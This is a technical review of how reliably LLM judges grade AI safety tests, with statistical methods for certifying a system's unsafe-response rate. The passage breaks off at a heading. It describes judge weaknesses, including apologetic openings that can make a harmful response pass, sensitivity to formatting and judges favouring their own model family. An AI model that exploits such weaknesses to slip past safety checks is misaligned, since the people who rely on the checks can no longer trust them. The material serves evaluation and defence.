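Researchers usually count an attack on a request as successful if the judge flags any of the responses, so false alarms accumulate. If a judge has a false alarm rate of 2.5% and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 2.5% for a single harmless response but 92% for 100 of them (1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰). A certifying body that used this rule would rate the same system as less safe if it collected more responses to each prompt.

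*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects reported attack success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people also considered harmful. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after correction. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first.

The researchers also offer an easier test set, ReliableBench, made up of the 41 requests on which the judges were most accurate. It raises the judges' average accuracy to 70%, from 57% according to the paper's text or 53% according to a caption. Part of the gain is probably luck, because the researchers chose the requests using the same accuracy figures. A certificate based on the smaller set would also cover less, since the set leaves out the harms that judges are worst at recognising.

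### Why "coin flip" overstates the case

People labelled only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, because most attacks fail and labelling thousands of plain refusals would have used up the budget. But without labels for the responses that StrongREJECT did not flag, nobody can estimate how many of them were harmful.

The corrected success rates also leave out harms the judge missed, because multiplying by precision only removes false alarms. Suppose a judge's reported success rate is 50% and its precision is 40%. The corrected rate is 20%. If the judge also missed half of the harmful responses, the true rate would be 40%.

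The selection also makes the judges look worse than they would on ordinary material. Suppose a system gives 1,000 harmless responses, StrongREJECT wrongly flags 50 of them, and people label only those 50. If a second judge wrongly flags 25 of the 50 and correctly passes the other 950, its accuracy is 50% on the labelled responses but 97.5% on all 1,000. A judge can therefore have near-chance accuracy on difficult responses and still reach the high agreement that earlier studies reported.

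The paper also swaps its class percentages, listing 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. The counts are probably right, because the paper also reports that responses became less frequent from level 1 to level 5. If so, more than three quarters of the responses that StrongREJECT flagged were harmless.

The four judges are specialised classifiers from 2024, and the HarmBench classifier is built on Llama 2, so the results are weak evidence about the error rates of current general-purpose models. They are still good evidence that accuracy can vary with the attack and the system under test.

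### Asking the same judge again

The simplest stress test is to give a judge the same response twice. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two small OpenAI judges on 29 questions. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

Judge models differ widely in how often their verdicts change across repeated runs, even when they come from the same company. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each at temperature 0 without changing the model version. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of general user requests, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5% to 10%. All four judges ran on one cloud platform, so the hosting may explain part of the difference.

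*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study by researchers at Meta, is closer to safety testing and uses stronger judges. It covers nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and most of its tasks concern safety or toxicity. The researchers repeated requests, added random characters to the judge's instructions and swapped the order of two opposing arguments. On average, this changed 2% of verdicts for the most stable judge, Claude 4.6 Opus, and 9% for the least stable, Grok-4.1 Reasoning. The researchers chose borderline items, so the rates would probably be lower on ordinary responses.

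Changed verdicts tend to involve responses near the threshold. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), one judge changed 2.9% of its verdicts on chemistry answers at least once in five runs. In every case, the judge's average probability that the answer met the criterion was within 0.1 of 0.5.

Many of these changes cancel out in an overall score. When *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reran an unchanged comparison of two models, 21.2% of the outcomes for individual prompts changed, but the overall score moved by only 0.5 to 1.2 points. A certificate based on a rate is therefore less affected by this noise than a decision about a single response.

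The remaining noise can still change whether a system near a limit passes. Suppose 20 of 1,000 verdicts change between two runs, and each change is equally likely to add or remove a flag. The number of flagged responses would typically differ by four or five (√20 ≈ 4.5), or nearly half a percentage point. A system measured at 4.8% against a tolerance of 5% could easily fail a second run. For the top grade in *AILuminate*, which allows 0.1%, the noise would be several times the limit.

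### Order, length and tone

When a judge compares two answers, swapping their order should not change the winner. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports that swapping changed 32% of verdicts for the smallest judge tested, Qwen3-1.7B, and 12% to 15% for four stronger MiniMax models. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) reports that 55.4% of verdicts reversed across four older families of open-weight models, and 78.8% for Gemma 2. A judge that picked at random would reverse its verdict about half the time, so a higher rate shows that the judge often chooses an answer because of its position.

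Length has a similar effect. Yang and colleagues padded answers with harmless filler text, and their measure of bias ranged from about 0.13 for the MiniMax models to 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B. More accurate judges were less biased in both tests, but none was free of bias.

Tone can matter even more. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), who reported that an apologetic opening alone could shift judges' preferences by up to 98%. This is a particular problem in safety tests because models often apologise when they refuse. A judge that has learned to associate apologies with safety could pass a response that apologises and then gives the harmful instructions.

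Translating a response should also not change the verdict on it. Vishnubhotla and colleagues translated English responses into five languages and compared each judge's verdicts across all six. Claude Haiku 4.5's safety verdicts matched 94% of the time on violence and similar subjects, but only 80% of the time on automated decisions and regulated advice. Google Translate produced the translations, so translation errors may account for some of the mismatches.

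For safety judges that label one response at a time, testers can vary the rubric instead of the order of the answers. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, asked judges whether records of AI agents' actions complied with a written safety policy. They reworded the policy, and three people checked that each new version had the same meaning. They also ran the original policy three times to measure how often verdicts changed anyway, and subtracted this noise:

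extra changes = changes after rewording − changes on identical reruns

| Judge | Changes on identical reruns | Extra changes after rewording, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8 |

Most of GPT-5.4-mini's verdict changes are noise, so it would seem very sensitive to wording if the noise were not subtracted. Restructuring the policy's sentences had the largest single effect, changing an extra 10.4% of Gemini's verdicts beyond noise. Moving the policy's exceptions to the front changed an extra 9.1% of DeepSeek's. GPT-5.6-sol, the one frontier-scale judge in the study, showed no changes beyond noise, but it was almost as noisy as GPT-5.4-mini. Adding irrelevant details such as version numbers to the policy changed 2.5% to 10.5% of the smaller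 judges' verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe, although some of those changes may also be noise.

Weng and colleagues then replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, which should change verdicts. The replacement changed 32% to 71% of them, almost all from unsafe to safe. Real changes had at least three times the effect of cosmetic ones for every judge, so the paper's figures do not support its conclusion that judges react to both with "comparable strength". Verdicts depended on the policy's content and, for most judges, also on its layout.

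People can also mislead a judge deliberately, so a certifying body should not assume that every error is accidental.

### RAND's Judge Reliability Harness

A judge that calls every response safe would pass any test that only checks whether its verdicts stay the same. A useful set of stress tests therefore also includes changes to the response that should alter the verdict. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes free software from RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, that runs both kinds of test. One model rewrites responses from a benchmark, a second model checks the rewrites, and a person can accept, edit or reject them before they go to the judge.

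The researchers tried the software on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table shows how often the four judges, on average, gave the expected verdict on two safety benchmarks. FORTRESS covers national security and public safety, and HarmBench covers harmful content more generally.

| Change to the response | FORTRESS | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (repeated runs) | 83% | 68% |
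| Spacing or indentation | 73–83% | 50–62% |
| Paraphrase | 58% | 72% |
| Longer version | 65% | 77% |
| Reversal of the correct verdict | 50% | 63% |

Changes to spacing and indentation gave the lowest scores on HarmBench, but on FORTRESS the judges did worse on paraphrases. Dev and colleagues' conclusion that formatting causes more trouble than changes in wording therefore holds for HarmBench but not for FORTRESS. The reversal test, in which a rewrite turns a safe response into an unsafe one or vice versa, is more worrying for certification because the judges gave the right verdict only half the time on FORTRESS.

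These scores are hard to interpret, because a judge can miss the expected verdict for reasons unrelated to the change. If it already disagreed with the label on the original response, it will probably disagree on the reformatted copy too. The first row gives a rough baseline, which is only 68% on HarmBench. Each benchmark sample also has only 10 to 16 responses, so one verdict can move a judge's score by up to ten points. The software is more useful to a certifying body than these first results, because the body can run it on its own judge with far more responses.

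On a fourth benchmark, AgentHarm, the judges read records of AI agents carrying out multi-step tasks. The researchers edited 16 records to add violations and another 16 to satisfy the rubric. They replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Opus 4.5 for this benchmark because Sonnet's written reasoning often contradicted its score.

| Judge | Accuracy | Violations missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 2 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
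| Llama 4 Maverick | 91% | 2 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 81% | 5 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81% | 2 of 16 | 4 of 16 |

Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the same accuracy but made opposite mistakes, so Claude would tend to certify unsafe agents and Gemini to fail safe ones. Llama 4 Maverick, by far the cheapest of the four, tied for first place, so a certifying body should not assume that a more expensive judge is more reliable.

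### Judges that favour their own family

The judge and the system under test may come from the same developer. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) calls this a conflict of interest, since a judge may favour responses that resemble its own.

This preference is hard to measure because a judge may favor its own family's answers simply because they are better. Awuni and colleagues had judges from four model families compare answers from all four. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers an average of 0.620 points out of 1 and the other families' answers 0.460. The other three judges also favored Qwen's answers, giving them 0.544, so the extra support from Qwen's own judge was only 0.076 points.

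The same comparison revealed a bias that the simple method had missed. The Yi judge appeared neutral because it gave Yi's answers 0.497, about the same as it gave other models' answers. The other judges gave Yi's answers only 0.421, so the Yi judge also overrated them by 7.6 points. Across the four families, judges overrated their own family's answers by 3.4 to 8.4 points.

Familiarity may explain part of the family effect. Text from a judge's own model family was more predictable to that judge, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%. If familiarity is the cause, choosing a judge from another company may not be enough to avoid the effect, because companies can train their models on similar data or on each other's output.

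Hiding the name of the system under test does little to reduce a judge's bias toward its own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answers higher than outside judges did. Even Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments, ranked them higher than the other judges did. Removing the models' names reduced the bias by only about 8%.

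Judges in both studies compared or ranked answers, so the results may not carry over to judges that label single responses as safe or unsafe. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, is closer to certification and found no strong sign of self-preference, except when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only judge. But it checked only whether judges gave their own model family a lower failure rate than other families. Like the simple comparison that made the Yi judge look neutral, this check could have missed a bias towards a relatively unsafe family. A better check is for a certifying body to have several judges and human experts label the same responses from the system under test, then see whether the judge from that system's model family misses more of the unsafe ones.

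### Why three judges may be little better than one

A panel of judges that decides by majority vote seems an obvious remedy for individual errors. How much it helps depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes. Suppose that each of three judges misses 20% of unsafe responses. If their errors are independent, the majority misses a response only when at least two judges do:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104, or 10.4%

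The panel has almost halved the misses. Now suppose all three judges miss the same 15% of unsafe responses, for example because the harm is subtle. To keep its total miss rate at 20%, each judge must also miss about 5.9% of the remaining unsafe responses, and we assume these errors are independent. The majority vote then misses the shared 15% and very few others.

| Errors of the three judges | Missed by each judge | Missed by the majority |
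|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 10.4% |
| Mostly shared | 20% | 15.8% |
| Entirely shared | 20% | 20% |

In the middle row, the correlation between two judges' errors is about 0.7, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. That is realistic for a panel of one model sampled several times. Yang and colleagues measured correlations of 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models. With Qwen3-1.7B, one vote gave 46.3% accuracy, three votes 47.5% and five votes 48.2%.

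Mixing models from different companies helps more, but less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a standard formula to convert a panel into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Kohli had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority answer of 100 people as the reference. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges provided 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, effective votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would provide only about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%.

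When all nine judges gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, although independent judges of the same quality would almost never all be wrong together. Some of those items were ambiguous, so the judges may have agreed on an answer that a reasonable minority of people also chose. The task also did not concern safety.

*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, found a similar pattern. Judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, and the 21 judge configurations amounted to about 2.6 effective votes. The panel still beat every individual judge, but adding a new model family is likely to help more than adding another prompt for a model already on the panel.

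Safety judges share errors too. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges were nearly unanimous about the responses to several kinds of request but consistently disagreed with the human labels. When three of the four judges misjudged a response, the accuracy of the fourth fell as low as 17%. If their errors had been independent, it would have stayed at its usual level of just over 50%. In RAND's AgentHarm test, the best panel of three made the same number of errors as GPT-4o alone.

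A split vote is still useful because it identifies responses that people should check. In *Jagged Judges*, disagreement among the nine models predicted which verdicts would change under challenge better than repeated runs of one judge did. But checking only split votes would miss errors that all the judges share. If 40 of 1,000 responses are unsafe and 15% of those fool all three judges, six unsafe responses will receive a unanimous verdict of "safe". Human experts must therefore also check a random sample of unanimous verdicts.

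## Statistical theory: what an imperfect judge can certify

A certifying body that knows both of a judge's error rates can correct the judge's count of unsafe responses. The correction is simple algebra, but estimating the error rates requires human labels, and at a low tolerance it can require more labels than grading the system by hand.

### The observed rate

Let r be the true share of unsafe responses, s the judge's sensitivity and f its false alarm rate. The judge flags a share s of the unsafe responses and a share f of the safe ones, so on average it reports s × r + f × (1 − r). Rearranged, this is

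observed rate = f + (s − f) × r

For the invented test of 1,000 responses described earlier, it gives 0.025 + 0.725 × 0.04, or the same 5.4% as the count.

In this formula, false alarms keep the average observed rate from falling below f. The judge also shrinks differences between systems, multiplying them by s − f, which statisticians call Youden's J. If J is 0, the judge reports the same average rate for every system, and no correction can recover the differences between them.

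Some judges come close to that. AICET's *Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations*, from the National University of Singapore, describes 14 models that judged feedback on 366 faulty school programs. They recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback, so J was only about 0.2. If the share of invalid feedback rose by ten percentage points, such a judge would report a rise of about two points. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback and wrongly rejected 16.2% of the valid feedback. Its J was 0.37, so its verdicts carried more information than those of the more agreeable models.

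On average, a judge with false-alarm rate f and sensitivity s overstates the unsafe rate when the true rate is below f / (f + 1 − s), because false alarms then outnumber misses, and understates it when the true rate is higher. *SARSteer* (2025), which presents a defence for models that process audio, compares a safety judge with 500 human labels. The judge raised 43 false alarms among 314 safe responses (13.7%) and missed 3 of 186 unsafe ones (1.6%). The paper concludes that its reported attack success rates are upper bounds. The formula supports this on average for true rates up to about 89%, provided that the judge errs equally often on all five models in the sample. But the judge would report an unsafe rate of about 13.7% even if every response were safe, so these upper bounds can't support a strict certificate.

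### Correcting a score

Solving the formula for r gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate − f) / (s − f)

Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model judges and add a confidence interval. Their interval covers two kinds of uncertainty: the judge has scored only a sample of possible responses, and people have checked the judge on only a limited calibration set. The approximate variance of the corrected rate is

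[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − r)² f(1 − f)/n₀ + r² s(1 − s)/n₁] / (s − f)²

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of judged responses, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of safe and unsafe calibration items. The last division, by J, matters most for weak judges; when J is 0.2, it multiplies the standard error by five.

Suppose a judge has an estimated sensitivity of 0.9 and an estimated false alarm rate of 0.05, based on 50 unsafe and 450 safe calibration items. It flags 8% of 10,000 responses. The corrected estimate of the unsafe rate is (0.08 − 0.05) / 0.85, or 3.5%. Treating the judge's error rates as exact gives a 95% interval of 2.9% to 4.2%. Including the uncertainty in those error rates widens the interval to about 0.9% to 5.8%, so the data do not rule out a true rate above 5%.

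Lee and colleagues also adjust the inputs slightly, for example by adding one correct and one incorrect verdict to each half of the calibration set. This keeps the interval from becoming too narrow when the judge makes few or no errors on a small set. If the corrected rate or either end of the interval is negative, they set it to zero.

In Lee and colleagues' simulations, with 1,000 judged responses and 200 calibration items, the method's 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. Intervals around the uncorrected score almost never did, except at a few true values. On real votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers, the method's intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time for all six models. However, they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, far too wide for a tolerance of a few per cent.

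A better mix of calibration items can narrow the interval. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten items of each kind to get a rough estimate of the judge's errors, then using that estimate to decide how to divide the rest. In the example above, their rule gives about eight safe items for every unsafe one, close to the 450 and 50 used. An equal split would make the interval about 30% wider, because most of the uncertainty comes from false alarms.

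### A test for certification

An interval describes how uncertain a rate is, while a certifying body must decide whether to issue a certificate. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn the correction into a statistical test with two hypotheses:

- H₀: the true unsafe rate is at or above the tolerance, α.
- H₁: the true unsafe rate is below α.

The body issues a certificate only if the data reject H₀, so the burden of proof is on the system. A type I error is certifying a system that fails the requirement, and the body chooses how much of this risk to accept, usually 5%. A type II error is refusing a system that meets the requirement.

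The test has four steps:

1. People label a small calibration set. The judge labels it too, and the body estimates s and f.
2. The body converts the tolerance into the rate that this judge would report for a system exactly at the limit: α′ = f + (s − f) × α.
3. It subtracts a safety margin from α′. For a 5% risk, the margin is 1.645 times the standard error.
4. The judge labels a much larger set of responses. The system passes if the observed rate is below the threshold from step 3.

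The standard error is the square root of the sum of three variance terms. The table gives their values for the judge above, with 10,000 judged responses and the same calibration set. Metrologists would record such terms in an uncertainty budget.

| Source of uncertainty | Variance term | At a 5% tolerance (millionths) | At a 0.5% tolerance (millionths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample of judged responses | α′(1 − α′)/n | 8.4 | 5.1 |
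| Estimated sensitivity | α² s(1 − s)/n₁ | 4.5 | 0.05 |
| Estimated false alarm rate | (1 − α)² f(1 − f)/n₀ | 95.3 | 104.5 |
| Total | | 108.2 | 109.7 |

At a 5% tolerance, α′ is 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.05 = 9.25%. The standard error is √0.0001082, or 1.04 percentage points, so the margin is 1.71 points and the threshold is about 7.5%. A system reaches that observed rate when its true rate is (0.075 − 0.05) / 0.85, or about 3%. A system at 3% would therefore pass only about half the time, although it is well within the tolerance. A system at 1% would pass about 95% of the time.

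Judging more responses would hardly help. Increasing the number from 10,000 to a million would raise the threshold only from 7.5% to 7.6%, because nearly 90% of the variance comes from the 450 safe calibration items.

At a 0.5% tolerance, α′ is 5.43% and the margin is 1.72 points, so the threshold is about 3.7%, which is below the judge's false alarm rate of 5%. Even a system that never gave an unsafe response would usually fail, because the judge would flag 5% of its responses on average. It would pass roughly one time in ten, mainly when the calibration set happened to overstate the judge's false alarm rate.

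The body could enlarge the calibration set, but the set would have to be impractically large. For a perfect system to have a 50% chance of passing, the body would need about 7,100 safe calibration items even with unlimited judge verdicts, and about 31,000 with 10,000 verdicts.

### How far the guarantee holds

Feng and colleagues describe their control of type I errors as a finite-sample guarantee, but their theorem is weaker than that. It limits the risk to the chosen 5% plus terms that shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of judged responses, unsafe calibration items or safe calibration items, depending on the term. The theorem doesn't give the size of these terms. For 50 unsafe items, 1/√50 is 0.14, so the extra risk may not be small compared with 5%.

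The test can fail when the calibration set is tiny. Suppose a judge raises no false alarms and has a true sensitivity of 70%, and the body checks it on only five unsafe items. The judge catches all five about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). The body then estimates a sensitivity of 100%, and the variance term for sensitivity becomes zero. At a 5% tolerance, this puts the threshold at about 4.6%. A system with a true rate of 6% has an expected observed rate of 4.2% and nearly always passes, so the real risk of certifying it is about 17%, not 5%.

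Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their normal approximations can fail when calibration sets are very small or unsafe responses are rare. They suggest Clopper–Pearson bounds, which use exact binomial probabilities. They also warn against choosing a judge and estimating its errors on the same data, since the winning judge was probably lucky on that data. The test assumes a single look at the results, and repeated looks require sequential monitoring methods.

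The team tested small language models on two datasets of toxic and hateful comments, and also tried the test on SafeRLHF, a dataset of potentially harmful conversations. The rate of wrong certifications stayed near the 5% target. With a good judge, the test certified more of the acceptable systems than human grading of the calibration set alone did, but with a poor judge it often certified fewer. The simulations used a tolerance of 25% and 100 human labels, so they are weak evidence about tolerances below 1%.

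An ideal version of the test, in which the body knows s and f exactly, beat every practical method. Feng and colleagues call the difference the "oracle gap". In the worked example at a 5% tolerance, knowing s and f exactly would raise the threshold from 7.5% to 8.8%. Systems with true rates up to about 4.4%, instead of 3%, would then have at least an even chance of passing.

One way to narrow the gap is to assume limits on the judge's errors, for example that its false alarm rate is below 20%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds such limits into the estimate of a system's failure rate. This saves labels only if the limits are true for the responses being tested. A certification body that takes the limits from a judge's past performance on easier material may issue certificates that the data do not support.

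### When people should grade the system instead

The worked example uses 500 human labels to check the judge. If people instead graded 500 random responses from the system itself, the body could certify the system at a 5% tolerance with up to 16 unsafe responses (3.2%). This is slightly better than the judge-based test, in which the system needs a true unsafe rate near 3% for an even chance of passing, so the 10,000 judge verdicts have added nothing.

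Feng and colleagues derive a condition for when the judge is worth using. For a system with an unsafe rate of 3% and a tolerance of 5%, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 needs a false alarm rate below about 1.7%. For an unsafe rate of 0.3% and a tolerance of 0.5%, the limit is about 0.17%. The required false alarm rate falls roughly in proportion to the unsafe rate that the body wants to measure.

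Lee and colleagues reach a similar result for estimating a rate. If 5% of responses are unsafe, a judge that is equally accurate on safe and unsafe responses must be right 95.8% of the time to beat human grading with the same number of labels, and this rises to 99.5% if only 0.5% are unsafe. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough at any win rate, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

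Newer models do not reverse this. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models check one another's answers on two difficult question sets, which gave 56 pairs of judge and tested model on each. Calibrating the judge took fewer human labels than direct grading for only six pairs on MMLU-Pro, a set of text questions, and for none on MMMU-Pro, which includes images.

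High accuracy did not guarantee that a judge would reduce the number of human labels needed. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet using it as a judge would have required four times as many human labels as direct grading. These figures are also optimistic because they leave out the work of finding enough correct and incorrect examples for the calibration set. Safety tests make that work much greater. If 1% of a system's responses are unsafe, people would have to read about 5,000 responses to find 50 unsafe ones.

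Direct grading can certify a strict tolerance with surprisingly few responses. If 0.5% of a system's responses were unsafe, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 598 would be 0.995⁵⁹⁸, or just under 5%. A body that grades such a sample and finds no unsafe response can therefore certify a 0.5% tolerance with 95% confidence. For a 0.1% tolerance, it needs 2,995 responses, again with none unsafe.

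This plan can fail good systems. A system with a true unsafe-response rate of 0.1% would give at least one unsafe response in 598, and so fail, about 45% of the time. The body can allow one unsafe response if it grades about 950 responses, but it must choose the rule before it sees any results.

The plan also treats the human graders as perfect. If they miss one unsafe response in ten, 598 clean results support a limit no lower than 0.56%. False alarms are a bigger problem, because a panel with the 2.8% error rate calculated earlier for a three-expert majority would wrongly label about 17 of 598 safe responses as unsafe. The body would therefore need a careful second review of every response the panel called unsafe.

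A calibrated judge has one advantage over direct grading, which is that the body can reuse the same 500 labels for many systems instead of collecting new labels for each. It may do this only if the judge makes the same errors on every system.

### Reviewing every flag

Another design uses the judge to choose which responses people read. Human experts review every response the judge flags, plus a random sample of those it passes. The body doesn't need to know s or f, because the experts count the unsafe responses among the flags and use the sample to estimate the number among the rest.

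Suppose that 10 of a system's 10,000 responses are unsafe. The judge from the worked example flags nine of them and about 500 safe ones. Experts read all 509 flagged responses and confirm that nine are unsafe. To show that fewer than 50 of the 10,000 responses are unsafe, the body must rule out 41 or more unsafe responses among the 9,491 that the judge did not flag. A random sample of about 690 of these with no unsafe response does this with 95% confidence. That sample has about a 7% chance of including the one unsafe response the judge missed, so the system has about a 93% chance of passing.

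| Design, at a 0.5% tolerance | Human labels | Chance that a system with a true rate of 0.1% passes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct grading, no unsafe responses allowed | 598 | 55% |
| Direct grading, up to two allowed | about 1,260 | 87% |
| Every flag and a sample of the rest | about 1,200 | 93% |

The advantage over direct grading is modest because people still have to label a large sample of the responses the judge passed. A judge with a false alarm rate of 0.5% would reduce the total to about 750 labels, with the same 93% chance of passing. In this design, false alarms waste experts' time but don't bias the result. The calculation covers only the 10,000 responses in the test, so a claim about the system's future responses needs a somewhat larger margin.

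Without the random sample of passed responses, the experts would find no misses, an error known as verification bias. Choi and colleagues handle this by dividing responses into groups, or strata, and sampling at random within each one. They estimate the overall rate as

Σ (share of responses in the group × unsafe rate in its sample)

A group that people read in full adds no sampling error. Choi and colleagues formed their groups from models' stated confidence instead of a judge's flags, and the method worked even though the confidence was often wrong. In simulations with 200 labels, the typical error in GPT-5.5's estimated accuracy was 2.5 percentage points when they sampled each group in proportion to its size, and 4.6 points when they sampled the same number from every group.

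*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) recommends fewer human reviews where the judge predicts human ratings well. It finds the largest savings when the judge is good at some kinds of rating and poor at others. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) gives a practical example. Its human raters checked samples from each of the judge's verdict categories without seeing the verdicts, and the paper then weighted the results to correct the overall rate. Certifying bodies should also hide the verdicts, since an expert who knows the judge flagged a response may look harder for a fault.

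A judge could also refer its uncertain cases to people. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) has the judge search the web when it is unsure and pass the case to a human if it remains unsure. The method limits the error rate among the verdicts the judge gives. For certification, a limit on all errors combined is too loose. If a judge gives 9,000 verdicts with an error rate of 1%, it makes 90 errors, and all 90 could be missed unsafe responses, whereas a tolerance of 0.5% allows only 50 in 10,000.

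### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the judge's total without estimating its sensitivity or false alarm rate. People label a random sample of the system's responses, and the body measures how much the judge overstates the unsafe rate there. It then subtracts that excess from the judge's rate on the larger set:

estimate = judge's rate on the large set − (judge's rate on the sample − human rate on the sample)

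Suppose a judge flags 8% of 10,000 responses as unsafe. In a sample of 500 that people also review, the judge flags 40 and people find 18 unsafe, so the judge's rate is too high by 22/500, or 4.4 percentage points. Subtracting this from 8% gives an estimated unsafe rate of 3.6%.

A refinement called PPI++ controls how much the judge counts:

estimate = human rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the sample)

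When λ is 1, this is ordinary PPI, and when λ is 0, it uses only the human labels. PPI++ sets λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. It also finds that the best version of PPI++ is as precise as any method can be for binary labels. The table applies the paper's formulas to the judge from the worked example and a system with a true rate of 3.5%.

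| Method, with 500 human labels | 95% margin of error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±1.6 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±2.4 |
| PPI | ±2.0 |
| PPI++ | ±1.3 |

Only PPI++ is more precise than the human labels alone, and here it is about as precise as 730 human labels without a judge. Feng and colleagues also found that PPI methods usually certified more of the acceptable systems than their own test did. They prefer their test because it reveals the judge's sensitivity and false alarm rate. A certification body can use PPI++ for the decision and report both rates alongside it.

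PPI needs human labels from a sample that matches the test, and Lee and colleagues show that it becomes biased if the calibration set contains a different share of unsafe responses. With the 50 unsafe and 450 safe items used above, PPI would on average estimate a rate of 4.5% for a system whose true rate was 3.5%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 3.5%, because it assumes only that s and f stay the same. PPI++ is therefore the better choice when people label a random sample of the system's own responses. Rogan–Gladen suits a reused or deliberately enriched calibration set, as long as the judge's error rates are stable.

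### Error rates that differ between systems

It is a strong assumption that a judge's error rates are stable, since the HarmBench classifier's accuracy varied with the system under test. Even a small difference in error rates can produce a wrong certificate.

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5% on the calibration set, but 87% and 2% on a new system's responses. If the new system's true rate is 6%, its observed rate is 0.02 + 0.85 × 0.06, or 7.1%. This is below the 7.5% threshold, so the certification body would probably certify a system that exceeds the 5% tolerance. A larger test would not fix this, because the calibration set does not represent the new system's responses.

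Comparisons between systems are even more fragile. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher. The table shows the results Fiedler got using one set of error rates for both models.

| Judge | Gemma's lead from raw scores | Gemma's lead after shared correction | J for Gemma | J for Qwen |
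|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | −12.7 points | −33.0 points | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −11.5 points | −21.8 points | 0.18 | 0.53 |

The raw scores had the wrong sign, and the correction increased the error. All four 95% intervals were entirely below zero, so a reader would have had good reason to trust the wrong answer. Because the correction divides by J, it also magnifies any mismatch between the calibration set and the system under test.

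Separate calibration for each model removed the false certainty but left the corrected intervals about 100 points wide. PPI++ with separate calibration correctly put Gemma ahead, but the estimated leads of 14.9 and 13.7 points were far too large.

Fiedler proposes that testers report each system's J and the difference in J between systems, with confidence intervals. They should also state which correction they used and whether the systems shared a calibration set. If J is low or differs between systems, testers should weaken their claims rather than pick the method with the most favourable result.

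These checks can reveal a problem but can't rule one out. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the intervals for the difference in J included zero. Shared correction still put Gemma behind by 8.9 and 5.7 points, with intervals that excluded zero. J can also stay the same while both error rates change, as in the example of the wrongly certified system, where J is 0.85 on both the calibration set and the new system. A certifying body should therefore compare sensitivity and the false alarm rate separately. This takes human labels from every system, which removes much of the saving from a shared calibration set.

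### Moving calibration to new material

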